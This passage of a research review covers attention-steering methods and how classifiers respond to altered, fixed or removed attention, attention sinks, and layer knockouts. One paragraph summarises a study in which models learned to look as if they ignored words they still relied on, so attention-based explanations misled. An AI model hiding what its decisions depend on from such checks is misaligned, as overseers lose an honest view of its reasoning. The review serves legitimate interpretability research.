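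The theory also explains why Guardieiro and colleagues don't select heads. A small constant bias barely changes a head that puts almost no attention on the instruction, so there is less reason to exclude that head.

They compared the three steering rules on 15 tasks with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Three of the tasks are multiple-choice, and the rest are scored on generated text. In two of the multiple-choice tasks, the model is instructed to answer as if it sought power or wealth, and success means choosing the matching option. In the third, TruthfulQA, success means choosing the true answer out of two. The table gives success rates in percent and, for contrast, the average over six tasks on expressing an emotion.

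| Task | Instruction only | PASTA | SpotLight | InstaBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking, multiple choice | 72 | 68 | 54 | 80 |
| Wealth-seeking, multiple choice | 88 | 92 | 82 | 94 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 73 | 66 | 73 | 73 |
| Emotions, generated text | 69 | 82 | 93 | 88 |

Steering every head clearly helped with emotions. On the multiple-choice tasks, the margins of error are 6 to 14 points, and the only clear difference between two methods is InstaBoost's lead over SpotLight on power-seeking. None of the methods beat the plain instruction on TruthfulQA, the only one of the three that tests whether the model picks a correct answer.

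InstaBoost's good record may partly come from its tuning. Guardieiro and colleagues chose its multiplier on validation data from a range that starts at 1, which leaves the model unsteered. Tuning could therefore switch InstaBoost off wherever it didn't help, and its TruthfulQA score, identical to that of the instruction alone, is consistent with that. Guardieiro and colleagues also tuned SpotLight, but its lowest target was 0.1, and they fixed PASTA's multiplier at 100.

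A language model also judged whether responses still addressed the question, on a scale from 0 to 2. SpotLight scored poorly at high targets. When told to sound sad and asked "How do you define art?", the steered model still answered at a target of 0.2, but at 0.4 it only expressed sadness and scored 0. With InstaBoost at $m = 19$, it still answered the question and scored 2.

Guardieiro and colleagues explain the difference with a theorem in which SpotLight takes too much attention away from the context. The theorem assumes that the instruction's attention mass ends up at or above the target, but SpotLight's own bound keeps that mass at or below the target in every row it edits. With a target of 0.4, the context loses at most 29% of its weight in any edited row. InstaBoost at $m = 19$ raises a head's attention on the instruction from 5% to 50%, so the context loses almost half of its weight,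 but the answer stayed relevant.

So the amount of attention lost doesn't seem to explain the result. Which heads lose it is a likelier cause. SpotLight at a target of 0.4 puts at least 29% of every head's attention on the instruction, even in heads that had put almost none there, whereas InstaBoost leaves those heads nearly unchanged. If this is the cause, it partly supports the PASTA argument that disturbing unrelated heads does harm. Guardieiro and colleagues did not test this explanation.

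### Changing the designated tokens along the way

SpotLight and InstaBoost emphasise the same tokens throughout the output. ATAR, the method in *Attention-Aligned Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Tian and Zhang, 2025), changes which tokens it emphasises as the model works. It has the model write one step of a plan, carry it out, and then write the next. While the model carries out a step, ATAR emphasises the original question and that step. It also steers harder when the model is less confident. To set the strength, it multiplies a base value by the average of $1/p$ over the probabilities $p$ of the tokens in a step, then caps the result. For three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the average is about 4.

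Most of their experiments use Selective Prompt Anchoring, which reweights the model's output logits after an extra pass with tokens masked, instead of editing attention. *PRISM-Δ* (2026) also describes the method as working at the logit level. The results are therefore better evidence about which tokens to emphasise than about the effects of changing attention weights. The table gives percent accuracy on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, and on T4D, where the model must choose an action based on what a character believes.

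| Emphasised tokens | Llama 3.1 8B, AQuA | Llama 3.1 8B, T4D | Phi-4-mini, AQuA | Phi-4-mini, T4D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none, but with planning | 53.15 | 35.28 | 58.66 | 38.83 |
| question, fixed strength | 48.03 | 38.17 | 62.60 | 48.47 |
| current step | 40.94 | 26.06 | 50.00 | 47.34 |
| question and all steps so far | 53.15 | 36.70 | 64.96 | 47.34 |
| question and current step | 55.51 | 40.01 | 68.50 | 49.47 |

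Updating the emphasised tokens helped only when they still included the question. Emphasising the current step alone lowered AQuA accuracy by about 12 points in Llama and 9 in Phi-4-mini, compared with planning without steering. Emphasising the question and current step worked better than also emphasising all the earlier steps. The strength of the steering mattered about as much as the choice of tokens. When Zhang, Tian and Zhang kept the question and current step but fixed the strength, Llama's AQuA accuracy fell from 55.51% to 47.64%.

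One experiment used PASTA to edit attention in an older Llama model. Accuracy on AQuA was 26.53%, against 24.17% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning, but the comparison does not separate the effect of steering from that of the planning format.

A classifier that reads a text once and outputs a label has no plan to follow. The closest equivalent to a plan would be to choose different tokens in different layers, which none of these studies tested.

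### From instructions to classification

These results apply only indirectly to classification, because most of the tasks are instruction following and question answering. The refusal tests and multiple-choice questions come closest, but their designated tokens were instructions. In a typical classification task, the designated tokens would be the words that reveal the class. Only HotpotQA resembles this, and human annotators chose its designated facts. Venkateswaran and Contractor leave open what happens when the emphasised text is unimportant or misleading, which would be a common problem for a classifier if an imperfect method chose its designated words.

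Short inputs raise another difficulty. The sentence pair about the swimming dog has 13 words, or 16 tokens with [CLS] and two separators if each word is one token. Four of these are designated, so a head that spread its attention evenly would give them 25%. SpotLight with a target of 0.1 would not change such a row and would act only in heads that concentrate on something else, such as a separator. Forcing most of the attention onto the four words would require a target far above 0.1, and the studies of generated text found harm at such targets.

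## The view that classifiers depend little on exact attention patterns

Researchers have overwritten attention in classifiers more crudely than any of these steering methods do, by giving every token in a head the same weight, fixing a head's pattern to its average over many other texts, or deleting the head. The classifiers often lost little accuracy. If a classifier tolerates such changes, some extra attention on a few words shouldn't harm or help it much. Most of these experiments date from 2019 to 2022 and used models that are now old, though a study from September 2026 repeats part of the work on newer ones.

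### Flattening and removing heads in BERT

Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, fine-tuned BERT-base on seven language tasks. They then flattened its attention without retraining, first in one head at a time and then in all 12 heads of one layer at a time. In a flattened head, every token gets the weight $1/L$ for an input of $L$ tokens, so the head still moves content between positions but no longer favors some tokens over others.

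On every task, flattening certain heads raised the score. The largest gain from flattening one head ranged from 0.1% on a sentence-similarity task to 1.2% on a paraphrase task. Flattening the whole first layer raised accuracy by 3.2% on RTE, a small natural language inference dataset. On two much larger datasets, flattening a layer lowered accuracy by up to 0.2%.

The 3.2% gain on RTE is weaker evidence than it looks, because it amounts to about nine of the 277 sentence pairs in the validation set and is the best result among 12 layers, chosen on the same data. The small losses on the larger datasets are probably more reliable. They suggest that a classifier can do without the learned attention patterns of one layer if the other eleven stay intact. Kovaleva and colleagues say their method could flatten several layers together, but they report results only for one head or one layer at a time.

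They also found two heads that link a verb to the participants in its action, such as "he" to "agitated" in "He was becoming agitated". Flattening either one did not lower accuracy on any task, so a head can attend to meaningful words even when the classifier doesn't depend on that head. Two other heads, which gave high weights to words that appeared in both input sentences, mattered for RTE and the similarity task.

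Michel and colleagues removed attention heads from BERT-base fine-tuned on MNLI, a large natural language inference dataset. They could remove all but the best of the 12 heads in any one layer without a statistically significant change in accuracy; the largest drop was 0.96%. They then removed heads from all layers together, starting with those the model's loss was least sensitive to. Accuracy changed little until about 40% of the heads were gone, then fell sharply.

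Results from removing heads in one layer are therefore a poor guide to removing them in all layers. The model stays largely accurate when any one layer is cut to a single head and the rest is left untouched, but keeping only one head in every layer would mean removing 92% of the heads, far beyond the point where accuracy collapsed.

### Heads that can be removed but not redirected

In *How Far Does BERT Look At* (2020), Guan, Leng and Li compared removal and flattening on the same heads. They used BERT-large trained on SQuAD, a task that requires marking the answer to a question in a passage. This task differs from classifying a whole text, but the model is the same kind of encoder. They sorted its 384 heads into four types by where each head attends, and changed all the heads of one type together, without retraining. The unmodified model's accuracy was 82.85%.

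| Head type | Mostly attends to | Share of heads (%) | Accuracy, heads removed (%) | Accuracy, heads flattened (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical | special tokens and punctuation | 13.28 | 81.42 | 53.17 |
| Dense | distant tokens, broadly | 26.04 | 79.92 | 74.68 |
| Dense and vertical | a mixture of these | 34.11 | 73.33 | 9.13 |
| Diagonal | the token itself and its neighbours | 25.56 | 4.59 | 1.27 |

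Removing the vertical heads lowered performance by less than 1.5 points, while removing the diagonal heads disabled the model. Guan and colleagues conclude that vertical heads are insignificant and that the exact weights in dense heads are trivial.

The last column complicates this, because flattening did more damage than removal for every type of head, with a difference of 64 points for the mixed type. This is probably because a head attending to a separator adds very little to the residual stream, whereas a flattened head adds an average of the whole input to every position, something the later layers never encountered in training. Redirecting a head may therefore do harm even when removing it is safe. The flattening results are more relevant to steering, which also redirects heads, although it would direct them to a few chosen words rather than the whole input.

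This also seems to contradict the small effects that Kovaleva and colleagues found, but they flattened at most 12 heads at a time, all in one layer, whereas there are about 51 vertical heads and 131 mixed ones, in many layers. SQuAD also requires the model to find exact words in a long passage, which is probably harder with blurred attention than assigning a single label.

### Constant attention in every layer

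The experiment closest to forcing attention in every layer of a classifier comes from Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* They ran each model on a set of unlabelled texts $D$ and averaged the attention matrices of each head $h$:

$$C^h = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i=1}^{|D|} A_i^h$$

They then used $C^h$ for every input. Tokens can still exchange information, but how much one position receives from another no longer depends on the words at those positions. They put the separators at fixed positions to make the averages meaningful.

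They tested the base and large versions of three encoders, BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, on four classification tasks and two tasks that label individual words. They froze each encoder and trained a new classifier on top of it, once with the original attention and once with the constant patterns. This classifier learns its own weighting of the tokens in each layer and passes the result through a small network.

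Scores fell by 8% on average, relative to the original, when all heads used constant patterns. When only half of the heads did, scores hardly fell and sometimes rose. The heads in that half were those that relied least on their own attention when each head could learn a mixture of its own attention and its constant pattern.

Hassid and colleagues infer that these encoders rely only moderately on attention that adapts to the input. They also state that no drop exceeded 20%, but their score for RoBERTa-base on CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, fell by a third. (The 20% may refer to averages over tasks.)

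The average drop of 8% also depends on what one compares it with. Hassid and colleagues tried other fixed patterns in RoBERTa-base, including one where each token attends only to itself, and one with all weights at zero. The trained classifier on top combines words by itself, so even an encoder with no attention gets a fair score. A more informative measure is how much of attention's benefit the average patterns preserve:

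$$\text{share kept} = \frac{s_{\text{average}} - s_{\text{none}}}{s_{\text{original}} - s_{\text{none}}}$$

The table gives scores out of 1 and this share, which is approximate because the scores have only two decimals.

| Task | Original attention | Average pattern | Self only | No attention | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 64% |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 40% |
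| MNLI (inference) | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 25% |
| CoLA (grammaticality) | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 58% |
| Names | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 91% |
| Parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 100% |

On MNLI, the average patterns preserve only about a quarter of what attention contributes, and only 13% in RoBERTa-large. This makes sense because deciding whether one sentence follows from another often means comparing particular words, and a constant pattern does not adjust when their positions change. For identifying names and parts of speech, most of the useful context comes from neighbouring words, which are always in the same position relative to the word being labelled.

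The relative loss from constant attention was also larger for models with higher original scores, which ranged from BERT at the lowest to DeBERTa at the highest. Hassid and colleagues take this as a hint that stronger models are stronger partly because they use attention better. If so, results from 2019 on BERT may understate how much later models depend on attention.

### Fixed patterns in newer models

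Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) tested this on decoders in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, aiming to reduce the compute needed for training. Partway through training a language model with 124 million parameters, they replaced the attention patterns of 25% of its heads with average patterns, then continued training. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well.

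Perplexity ended up about 0.7% higher than with ordinary attention when the replacement came between 25% and 60% of the way through training, and 8.2% higher when it came after training had finished. The same kind of change thus raised perplexity more than ten times as much when the model had no chance to adapt.

The exact pattern mattered little once the model could adapt. Li and colleagues compared five kinds of fixed pattern, including a random one, at a replacement rate of 25%. The best raised perplexity by 0.66% and the worst by 0.78%. The choice of which heads to replace mattered more. Li and colleagues chose the heads whose attention varied least between texts, and replacing random heads from the same layers instead nearly doubled the increase in perplexity.

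They also fine-tuned these models for classification. Replacing a quarter or half of the heads changed accuracy by less than 0.8 points on SST-2 and on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages. The same was true of a model with a billion parameters. This is good evidence that a modern classifier can learn to work with many heads that ignore the content of the input.

Replacing 10% of Qwen3-4B's heads without retraining lowered accuracy by an average of 0.37 points across five tasks, with changes on single tasks between −1.13 and +0.33 points. Replacing more heads lowered accuracy further. The heads were chosen because their attention was already nearly constant.

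Outside classification, *Why Attention Fails* (2025) reports that transformers for forecasting time series performed about equally well on most datasets with zero, average or fixed attention. But *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (2025) finds a clear gap on some tasks, and attributes it largely to *induction heads*, which find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy what followed it. A fixed pattern can't do this because the position of the earlier occurrence changes with the input. The same limitation would explain the poor result on MNLI.

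### The dispute over attention as explanation

A separate debate produced more evidence that altering attention has little effect on classifiers. People often explain a prediction by displaying attention weights as a heat map over the text. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that these heat maps are misleading if very different weights would lead to the same prediction.

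Jain and Wallace's main models were recurrent networks, not transformers. Each network processed the text in both directions and produced a vector for each word, and a single attention layer took a weighted average of these vectors for the final decision. In one negative film review, the model attended mainly to "waste". Jain and Wallace moved the attention to "was" and got the same prediction. They also shuffled the attention weights for each text 100 times, and the typical change in the prediction was often small. Finally, they searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the predicted probabilities by no more than 0.01, and they usually found some.

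A little algebra shows why this is easy. With two classes, the model's score for a text is a weighted average of one number per word, $\sum_t \alpha_t z_t$, where $z_t$ is the score that word $t$'s vector would get alone. Raising the mass on the designated words from $p$ to $p'$, as in the steering formula, leaves the proportions within each group unchanged. The score therefore changes by

$$(p' - p)\,(\bar z_D - \bar z_R)$$

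where $\bar z_D$ is the average over the designated words and $\bar z_R$ the average over the rest, both weighted by attention. If the network has already spread the evidence over all the positions, these averages are nearly equal, and even a large shift has little effect. The vector at "was" presumably contained much of what the network had read at "waste". For a transformer, this calculation applies at most to the readout token's attention in the last layer, because shifts in earlier layers also change the vectors themselves.

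One exception was detecting diabetes from hospital notes, where a few words reliably indicate the disease. Shuffling the attention changed the prediction a lot for patients whom the model had classified as diabetic. Exact attention therefore seems to matter most when a few words contain most of the evidence, which is also when forcing attention onto chosen words is most attractive.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace treated the weights as if they were independent of the rest of the model. The film reviews average 179 words, and a text of that length has 179 weights. These have to sum to 1 and produce the same score, which leaves 177 dimensions in which to vary them. It is therefore unsurprising that alternative weights can be found for each text separately, and finding them doesn't show that any trained model would attend that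 way.

They therefore trained new models to match the original model's predictions while attending as differently as possible. They also trained models with uniform attention. As a further check, they used the attention weights from the original and alternative models to guide a simpler network that sees each word without its context. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, and shows only the alternative models whose weights guided the simpler network.

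| Dataset | Original | Uniform | Alternative | Simpler network, original weights | Simpler network, alternative weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.690 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.938 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST (sentiment) | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.815 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

On the film reviews, the alternative model classified as well as the original, although their attention differed by almost the maximum the measure allows. But the simpler network did worse with the alternative model's weights than with uniform weights (0.863). So ordinary training puts attention on informative words. The full classifier can classify well without this because its word vectors already contain context.

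Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention can still serve as a plausible explanation. Their accuracy results mostly support the view that exact attention patterns matter little, though the diabetes dataset is again the exception.

Later work raised doubts about how far the training method generalises. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that it failed to produce different attention on question answering and natural language inference, the kinds of task where constant and flattened attention also did badly. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) objects that a model trained to copy another's predictions must also copy its mistakes, which limits how much its attention can differ.

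In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2020) trained models with a penalty for attending to designated words, the reverse of supervision that directs attention toward chosen words. The models learned to give the penalized words little attention while still relying on them, with little loss of accuracy. Low attention to a word therefore doesn't prove that the model ignores it, since the information can travel through other positions. But the penalty encouraged the models to learn such indirect routes, and an ordinary classifier whose attention is altered only after training may not have them.

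### Flat patterns and concentrated ones

Taking attention away from a few words is also a much smaller change than forcing attention onto them. If a head spreads its attention evenly over the swimming-dog example, removing the 25% on the four designated tokens would increase the weight of each of the other twelve by a third. Applying PASTA's multiplier would cut the combined share of those twelve tokens from 75% to 3%.

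Uniform and average patterns are also mild, since they make a head less selective but still let the whole input through. Only one pattern in these experiments puts all of each row's mass on a single token. In it, each token attends only to itself, and Hassid and colleagues found that it performed about as badly as no attention. That result is a poor guide to steering, because tokens that attend only to themselves exchange no information, while steering would at least spread the content of the designated tokens. None of these studies tested a pattern that concentrates attention on a few informative words in every layer.

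The other major difference is retraining. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models with the altered attention, Li and colleagues continued training after the change, and Hassid and colleagues trained a new classifier on top of the frozen encoder. Kovaleva, Michel, Guan and their colleagues altered BERT models without retraining them. Those models lost little accuracy when the changes were limited to one layer or to carefully chosen heads, but lost much of it when the changes reached many important heads. Steering a finished classifier in every layer is more like the last case.

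The view is most convincing for simple tasks. Wiegreffe and Pinter's model, which classified news articles as being about business or world affairs, reached an F1 score of 0.964 with learned attention and 0.960 with uniform attention. When learned attention improves a classifier this little, steering its attention toward chosen tokens probably won't improve it much either.

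## What loses attention when designated tokens gain it

Steering attention toward designated tokens in every layer of a trained classifier can lower its accuracy in at least three ways. It can reduce the attention on other words that the model needs. It can cause every position to receive the same information. It can also prevent an early layer from combining two words when a later layer needs that combination. All three effects follow from the attention formula, but the measurements so far mostly concern the first.

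### Attention taken from other tokens

Since each row sums to 1, a steering rule that raises the designated mass in row $i$ from $p$ to $p'$ has to take the difference from the other tokens. If it scales them all alike, token $j$ loses

$$A_{ij}\,\frac{p'-p}{1-p}$$

Each of them loses the same fraction of its weight, so the tokens that had the most attention lose the most in absolute terms.

An attention head usually gives most of its attention to a few tokens. *Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) defines a head's focus set as the smallest set of tokens that holds 80% of its attention. In texts of about 250 tokens, this set contained fewer than 30, and it stayed small as the texts got longer. Suppose a head has 80% of its attention on its focus set and 2% on designated tokens outside it. PASTA's multiplier of 100 would cut the focus set's share to 27%, while SpotLight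 with a target of 0.1 would leave it at 74%.

Luo and colleagues studied a different kind of steering, which adds a fixed vector to every query to make a language model, for example, more truthful or more power-seeking. This changes the attention logits without targeting designated tokens. They measured each head at each output step as a separate case. With a power-seeking vector, the focus set lost at least a tenth of its attention in 31% of cases and at least a quarter in 10%. SpotLight at its usual target could not directly cause a loss of even a tenth.

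Steering every head of Llama-3.1-8B also lowered its accuracy on ARC, a multiple-choice science test, from 66.3% to 34.2%. Some mistakes looked like failures to attend to part of the question. One maths problem gave the cost of a pizza delivery as $15, and the steered model replied that the cost was not provided. In a sample of 100 such problems, 11% of the steered model's answers wrongly claimed that information was missing, compared with none of the unsteered model's.

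To test whether lost attention caused the errors, Luo and colleagues found the directions in each steering vector that shift attention from the focus set to other tokens, then removed them in the 20% of heads most prone to such shifts. The table gives a truthfulness score, which the steering was meant to raise, and the average accuracy on two other tasks (choosing the right ending for a passage and solving maths problems).

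| Steering | Truthfulness score | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 46.1 | 72.9 |
| all heads | 65.6 | 29.3 |
| only the 20% of heads most at risk | 54.5 | 43.8 |
| only the other 80% | 58.2 | 56.6 |
| all heads, harmful directions removed in the 20% | 64.1 | 62.6 |
| all heads, vectors only shortened in the 20% | 64.5 | 36.4 |

In the last two rows, both versions raised truthfulness by about the same amount, and the vectors in the risky heads had the same length, but removing the harmful directions preserved 26 points more accuracy. So the damage depended on where the attention went, not just on how hard the model was steered. The table also gives the PASTA view some support, because a fifth of the heads did more harm than all the others together. But steering only the other 80% still lowered accuracy by 16 points.

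These results don't show that forcing attention onto informative words would do the same damage. Query steering often moved attention to tokens that were of little use to the model. A word that reveals the class may already be in the focus set, so some of the attention would only move from one useful word to another.

### Large losses without large errors

*Inherited Heads* (Das, 2026) comes closer to forcing attention onto chosen tokens. Das played audio language models a recording of six people speaking in turn and asked what one of them was talking about. In 100 selected heads, Das added a bias $B$ to the attention logits of a target speaker's tokens and subtracted $B$ from those of the other five speakers' tokens. Das left the logits of the written prompt and the attention sink unchanged.

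Ultravox described the target speaker in 8.0% of trials without steering, 98.7% with a bias of 5 and 99.0% with a bias of 10,000. The effect had levelled off by a bias of 5, which multiplies the target's attention weights by $e^5 \approx 148$ relative to the prompt, more than PASTA does.

Das also measured where the target's extra attention came from. At a bias of 2, 82% came from the other speakers. At a bias of 5, only 17% did, while 42% came from the prompt and 41% from the attention sink. At a bias of 10,000, 56% came from the sink.

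The source of the target's added attention changes as the bias grows. Suppose a head gives 2% of its attention to the target, 10% to the other speakers, and 88% to the prompt and the sink. A bias of 2 raises the target to 14% and takes most of the gain from the other speakers, who drop to about 1%. A bias of 5 raises the target to 77%, but the other speakers started with only 10%, so at least 65 of the 75 points gained must come from the prompt and the sink. Lowering the logits of competing tokens therefore doesn't protect the rest of the input when the steering is strong.

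Das also applied the focus-set measure and found that, at a bias of 5, the focus set lost at least a tenth of its attention in 75.8% of cases, compared with the 31% that Luo and colleagues reported. The model still described the right speaker almost every time, so a large loss of attention from the focus set does not necessarily ruin a prediction. The target's tokens contained everything the model had to describe, and more than 90% of the model's 1,024 heads remained free to attend to the prompt.

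That makes the result encouraging for classifiers whose designated words are enough to identify the class. It is weaker evidence about steering every head. The scoring was also lenient. A program matched each description to a speaker by the words the description shared with the transcripts, so a description with wrong details could still count as correct. Das traced the source of the attention in only one of his three audio models.

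### The same update at every position

Forcing can also make the rows of the attention matrix more alike. Suppose that every position gives the same weight $w_j$ to token $j$. The output of the head at position $i$ is then

$$o_i = \sum_j w_j v_j = o$$

which no longer depends on $i$. If this happens in every head of a layer, the layer's attention step adds one shared vector $u$ to all positions. For any two positions $i$ and $k$,

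$$(x_i + u) - (x_k + u) = x_i - x_k$$

so the step leaves the difference between them as it was. It can't give "bed" any information that it doesn't also give "dog". If every layer works this way, each position ends up with its own token plus the same summary of the designated ones. In the swimming-dog example, the model would have to compare "swims" with "sleeping" inside its feed-forward networks, using a summary that mixes both.

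Real steering usually stops short of this. Take a single designated token that has the same mass $p'$ in two rows, and let $r_i$ be the average value of the other tokens, weighted as in row $i$. The two outputs then differ by

$$o_i - o_k = (1-p')(r_i - r_k)$$

If a single designated token held 0.05 of each row's attention beforehand, PASTA's multiplier reduces the difference between rows to 17% of its original size, while SpotLight with a target of 0.1 keeps 95% of it. Rows can stay more distinct when there are several designated tokens, because these rules preserve the proportions in which each row divides attention among them. A rule that required an even split, like the training target Stacey and colleagues used for [CLS], would also remove the differences in those proportions if applied to every position.

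Most transformers normalise each position's vector before the next layer, so adding the same large vector everywhere also shrinks the differences between positions. Kobyzev, Ghaddar and colleagues (2025), in *Integral Transformer*, discuss a related problem called rank collapse, in which the vectors at many positions become nearly alike in deeper layers. Rank collapse from steering is a prediction from the algebra, not a measured result.

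Guan and colleagues' experiment on flattening attention heads in BERT is the closest test, because uniform weights also make all rows of the attention matrix identical. Flattening heads did far more damage than removing them, even though a removed head also gives every position the same update, zero. So the content of the shared vector must matter too, not just the fact that every position receives it.

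### How forcing can flip "not good"

An early layer may need to combine words before a later one reads the result. Imagine a tiny sentiment classifier with two layers, in which one number at each position stands for sentiment. In the phrase "not good", the token "good" starts at +1. In the first layer it gives 0.8 of its attention to "not", which has a value of −2, and 0.2 to itself, with a value of 0. Its new sentiment is

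$$1 + 0.8 \times (-2) + 0.2 \times 0 = -0.6$$

In the second layer, the readout token reads this number from "good" and correctly classifies the phrase as negative.

Now suppose an experimenter designates "good", since it looks like the word that expresses sentiment, and applies PASTA's rule in both layers. In the first layer, the weight on "not" shrinks from 0.8 to 0.008. After rescaling it is $0.008/0.208 \approx 0.038$, and the sentiment at "good" becomes

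$$1 + 0.038 \times (-2) \approx +0.92$$

The classifier now labels the phrase positive. The second layer can't correct this by attending more to "good", because the negation never reached that position. If the experimenter forces attention only in the second layer, "good" still holds −0.6 when the readout token attends to it, and the classification stays correct.

A much weaker multiplier would also flip the answer. Any multiplier above 4 pushes the weight on "not" below 0.5, which turns the sentiment positive. SpotLight with a target of 0.1 would change nothing, because "good" already gives itself 0.2. Designating both words would also change nothing, because there is no other token to lose attention. The damage in this example therefore comes as much from leaving out "not" as from forcing the early layer, and a good human rationale would probably include that word.

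The example is invented, and a real classifier has other ways to handle negation. Another head might carry information from "not" to "good", or the readout token might attend to "not" directly. Steering one head would leave these routes intact, but applying the same rule to every head in every layer weakens them all.

### What attention sinks do

Much of the attention that the designated tokens gained in Das's experiment came from the sink, so whether forcing does harm may depend on what sinks do. In *EDIT*, Sun, Feng and Wang (2025) attribute sinks to the rule that each row of attention weights must sum to 1. When nothing in the input matches a query well, the attention still has to go somewhere, and it tends to go to one particular token.

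The tokens that receive the most attention vary by model. In language models, the first token often does. In the image classifiers that Sun and colleagues examined, [CLS] received more than ten times as much attention as the average patch. Lu, Liao and colleagues (2025) found in *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* that two or three image patches act as sinks in CLIP, and that these patches have unusually small value vectors once they become sinks.

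Small values let a head do almost nothing. Let $s$ be the attention on the sink, $v_s$ its value, and $r_i$ the average value of all the other tokens, weighted by their attention. The head's output is

$$o_i = s\,v_s + (1-s)\,r_i$$

With $v_s$ near zero and $s = 0.9$, the head passes on only a tenth of what it would otherwise add.

Forcing can activate a head that otherwise attends mostly to the sink. Suppose a head gives 90% of its attention to the sink, 2% to the designated tokens and 8% to the rest. With PASTA's multiplier, these shares become 30%, 67% and 3%. The other words lose only about 5 percentage points of attention, but the head now contributes about 34 times as much of the designated tokens' content. Any harm would come from that added content. BERT's vertical heads, which were safer to remove than to flatten, are probably an example.

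### Whether sinks must be preserved

Kobyzev and colleagues review several studies suggesting that language models do worse when they can no longer attend to the first token or to other special tokens. They also trained language models from scratch with modified attention. Their own method averages several sets of logits before the softmax, which reduces attention to the sink without eliminating it. The two rival methods allow negative weights, and 41% and 50% of their weights on the first token were negative.

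On eight benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, a small model with ordinary attention averaged 39.8%. The two rival methods reached 40.3% and 40.5%, and the averaging method reached 41.2%. All three worked slightly better when applied only to the upper half of the layers than when applied to every layer. In a separate comparison, the model scored 39.0%, below ordinary attention, when the averaging method was applied only to the lower half. These differences are small, and the methods change more than the attention sink, so the results are only weak evidence that some sink attention is worth keeping, particularly in the lower layers.

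Lu and colleagues tested sinks more directly by replacing them with nearby ordinary patches at different depths of CLIP's 24-layer image encoder. The sinks form about halfway through. Before that point, replacing the patches that would become sinks had no effect on matching pictures with captions, because other patches became sinks instead. Replacing established sinks lowered performance gradually, since substitutes could still take over. Removing the substitutes as well lowered performance considerably.

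Replacing the sinks in the final layers had the opposite effect, raising the share of captions for which the model ranked the right picture first from 35.33% to 37.47% on one dataset. Classification on ImageNet improved much less. CLIP's accuracy rose from 75.96% to 76.26%, and that of DINOv2, another vision transformer, stayed at 78.62%. Lu and colleagues explain that [CLS] gathers most of its information about the image in the last layers, where a sink only draws attention away from useful patches.

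These results are consistent with each other if sinks are useful while the model is still building its representations but mostly interfere once the readout token collects the result. Forcing attention in every layer would then do harm in the middle layers, even if it helped in the final ones. However, Lu and colleagues moved the attention to ordinary neighbouring patches rather than to a few designated ones, so their gain does not show that forcing attention in the final layers would help.

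A model can also learn to work without its usual sink. Sun and colleagues trained image classifiers in which the patches cannot attend to [CLS], and report consistent improvements over DeiT3, the standard design they started from. But they also added layers through which [CLS] gathers information from the patches, so the improvements may not come from removing the sink. A classifier that is already trained could not adapt to losing its sink in this way.

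An experimenter could protect the sink by keeping its share $s$ fixed and letting the designated tokens take attention only from the rest. The steering formula then becomes

$$p' = (1-s)\,\frac{mp}{mp + 1 - s - p}$$

In the head that gives 90% to the sink and 2% to the designated tokens, a multiplier of 100 would raise the designated mass to just under 10% instead of 67%. The head would stay mostly idle, while heads with little attention on the sink would respond to steering almost as before. Comparing this rule with ordinary steering would show how much of the harm comes from taking attention away from the sink. Das proposes, but has not run, a complementary test that changes only the attention to the sink to see how much of the steering effect remains.

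## Which layers carry the information a classifier uses

Replacing CLIP's attention sinks did harm in the middle layers but helped slightly in the last ones. To find out which layers a prediction depends on, Khan and colleagues (preprint, November 2026) blocked one route between tokens in a few layers at a time in Laya, the 28-layer classifier introduced earlier. Blocking a single route in every layer left Laya's accuracy intact, but removing fewer than a fifth of its heads cut accuracy by more than half.

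### A classifier with two sources of evidence

Laya scores each answer option at the marker in front of it. The option's description states the rule, so it should determine the answer. But the option's name, such as "billing", normally points to the same answer, so ordinary accuracy can't show whether the model uses the description or the name.

Khan and colleagues mismatched the options' names and descriptions by moving each name to the next option's description. They left the text, question and descriptions unchanged. If billing was the right answer, its description now had another name, and the name "billing" came before a wrong description. A model that chooses the option now called "billing" has relied on the misleading name.

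After fine-tuning on 2,818 synthetic examples, Laya answered 86.4% of 951 synthetic test questions correctly with the original names. With the names moved, it followed the misleading name on 58.8% of questions and chose the right description on 33.1%. The released version behaved similarly (52.7% and 29.8%), so the fine-tuning did not create the problem.

### One route blocked in four layers or in all 28

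The researchers ran the knockouts on 320 of the questions, 80 from each of four sets of options. They zeroed the attention from each marker to either the name or the description of its own option, in all 16 heads of the chosen layers. The table gives the results for the fine-tuned model, with layers counted from zero.

| Marker cannot attend to | Layers | Follows misleading name (%) | Accuracy, original names (%) |
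|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing blocked) | none | 66.9 | 90.3 |
| its name | 12 to 15 | 56.6 | 90.6 |
| its name | 14 to 17 | 16.2 | 90.0 |
| its name | 18 to 21 | 51.6 | 90.3 |
| its name | all 28 | 3.8 | 90.6 |
| its description | 14 to 17 | 86.2 | 88.4 |
| its description | all 28 | 88.1 | 88.4 |

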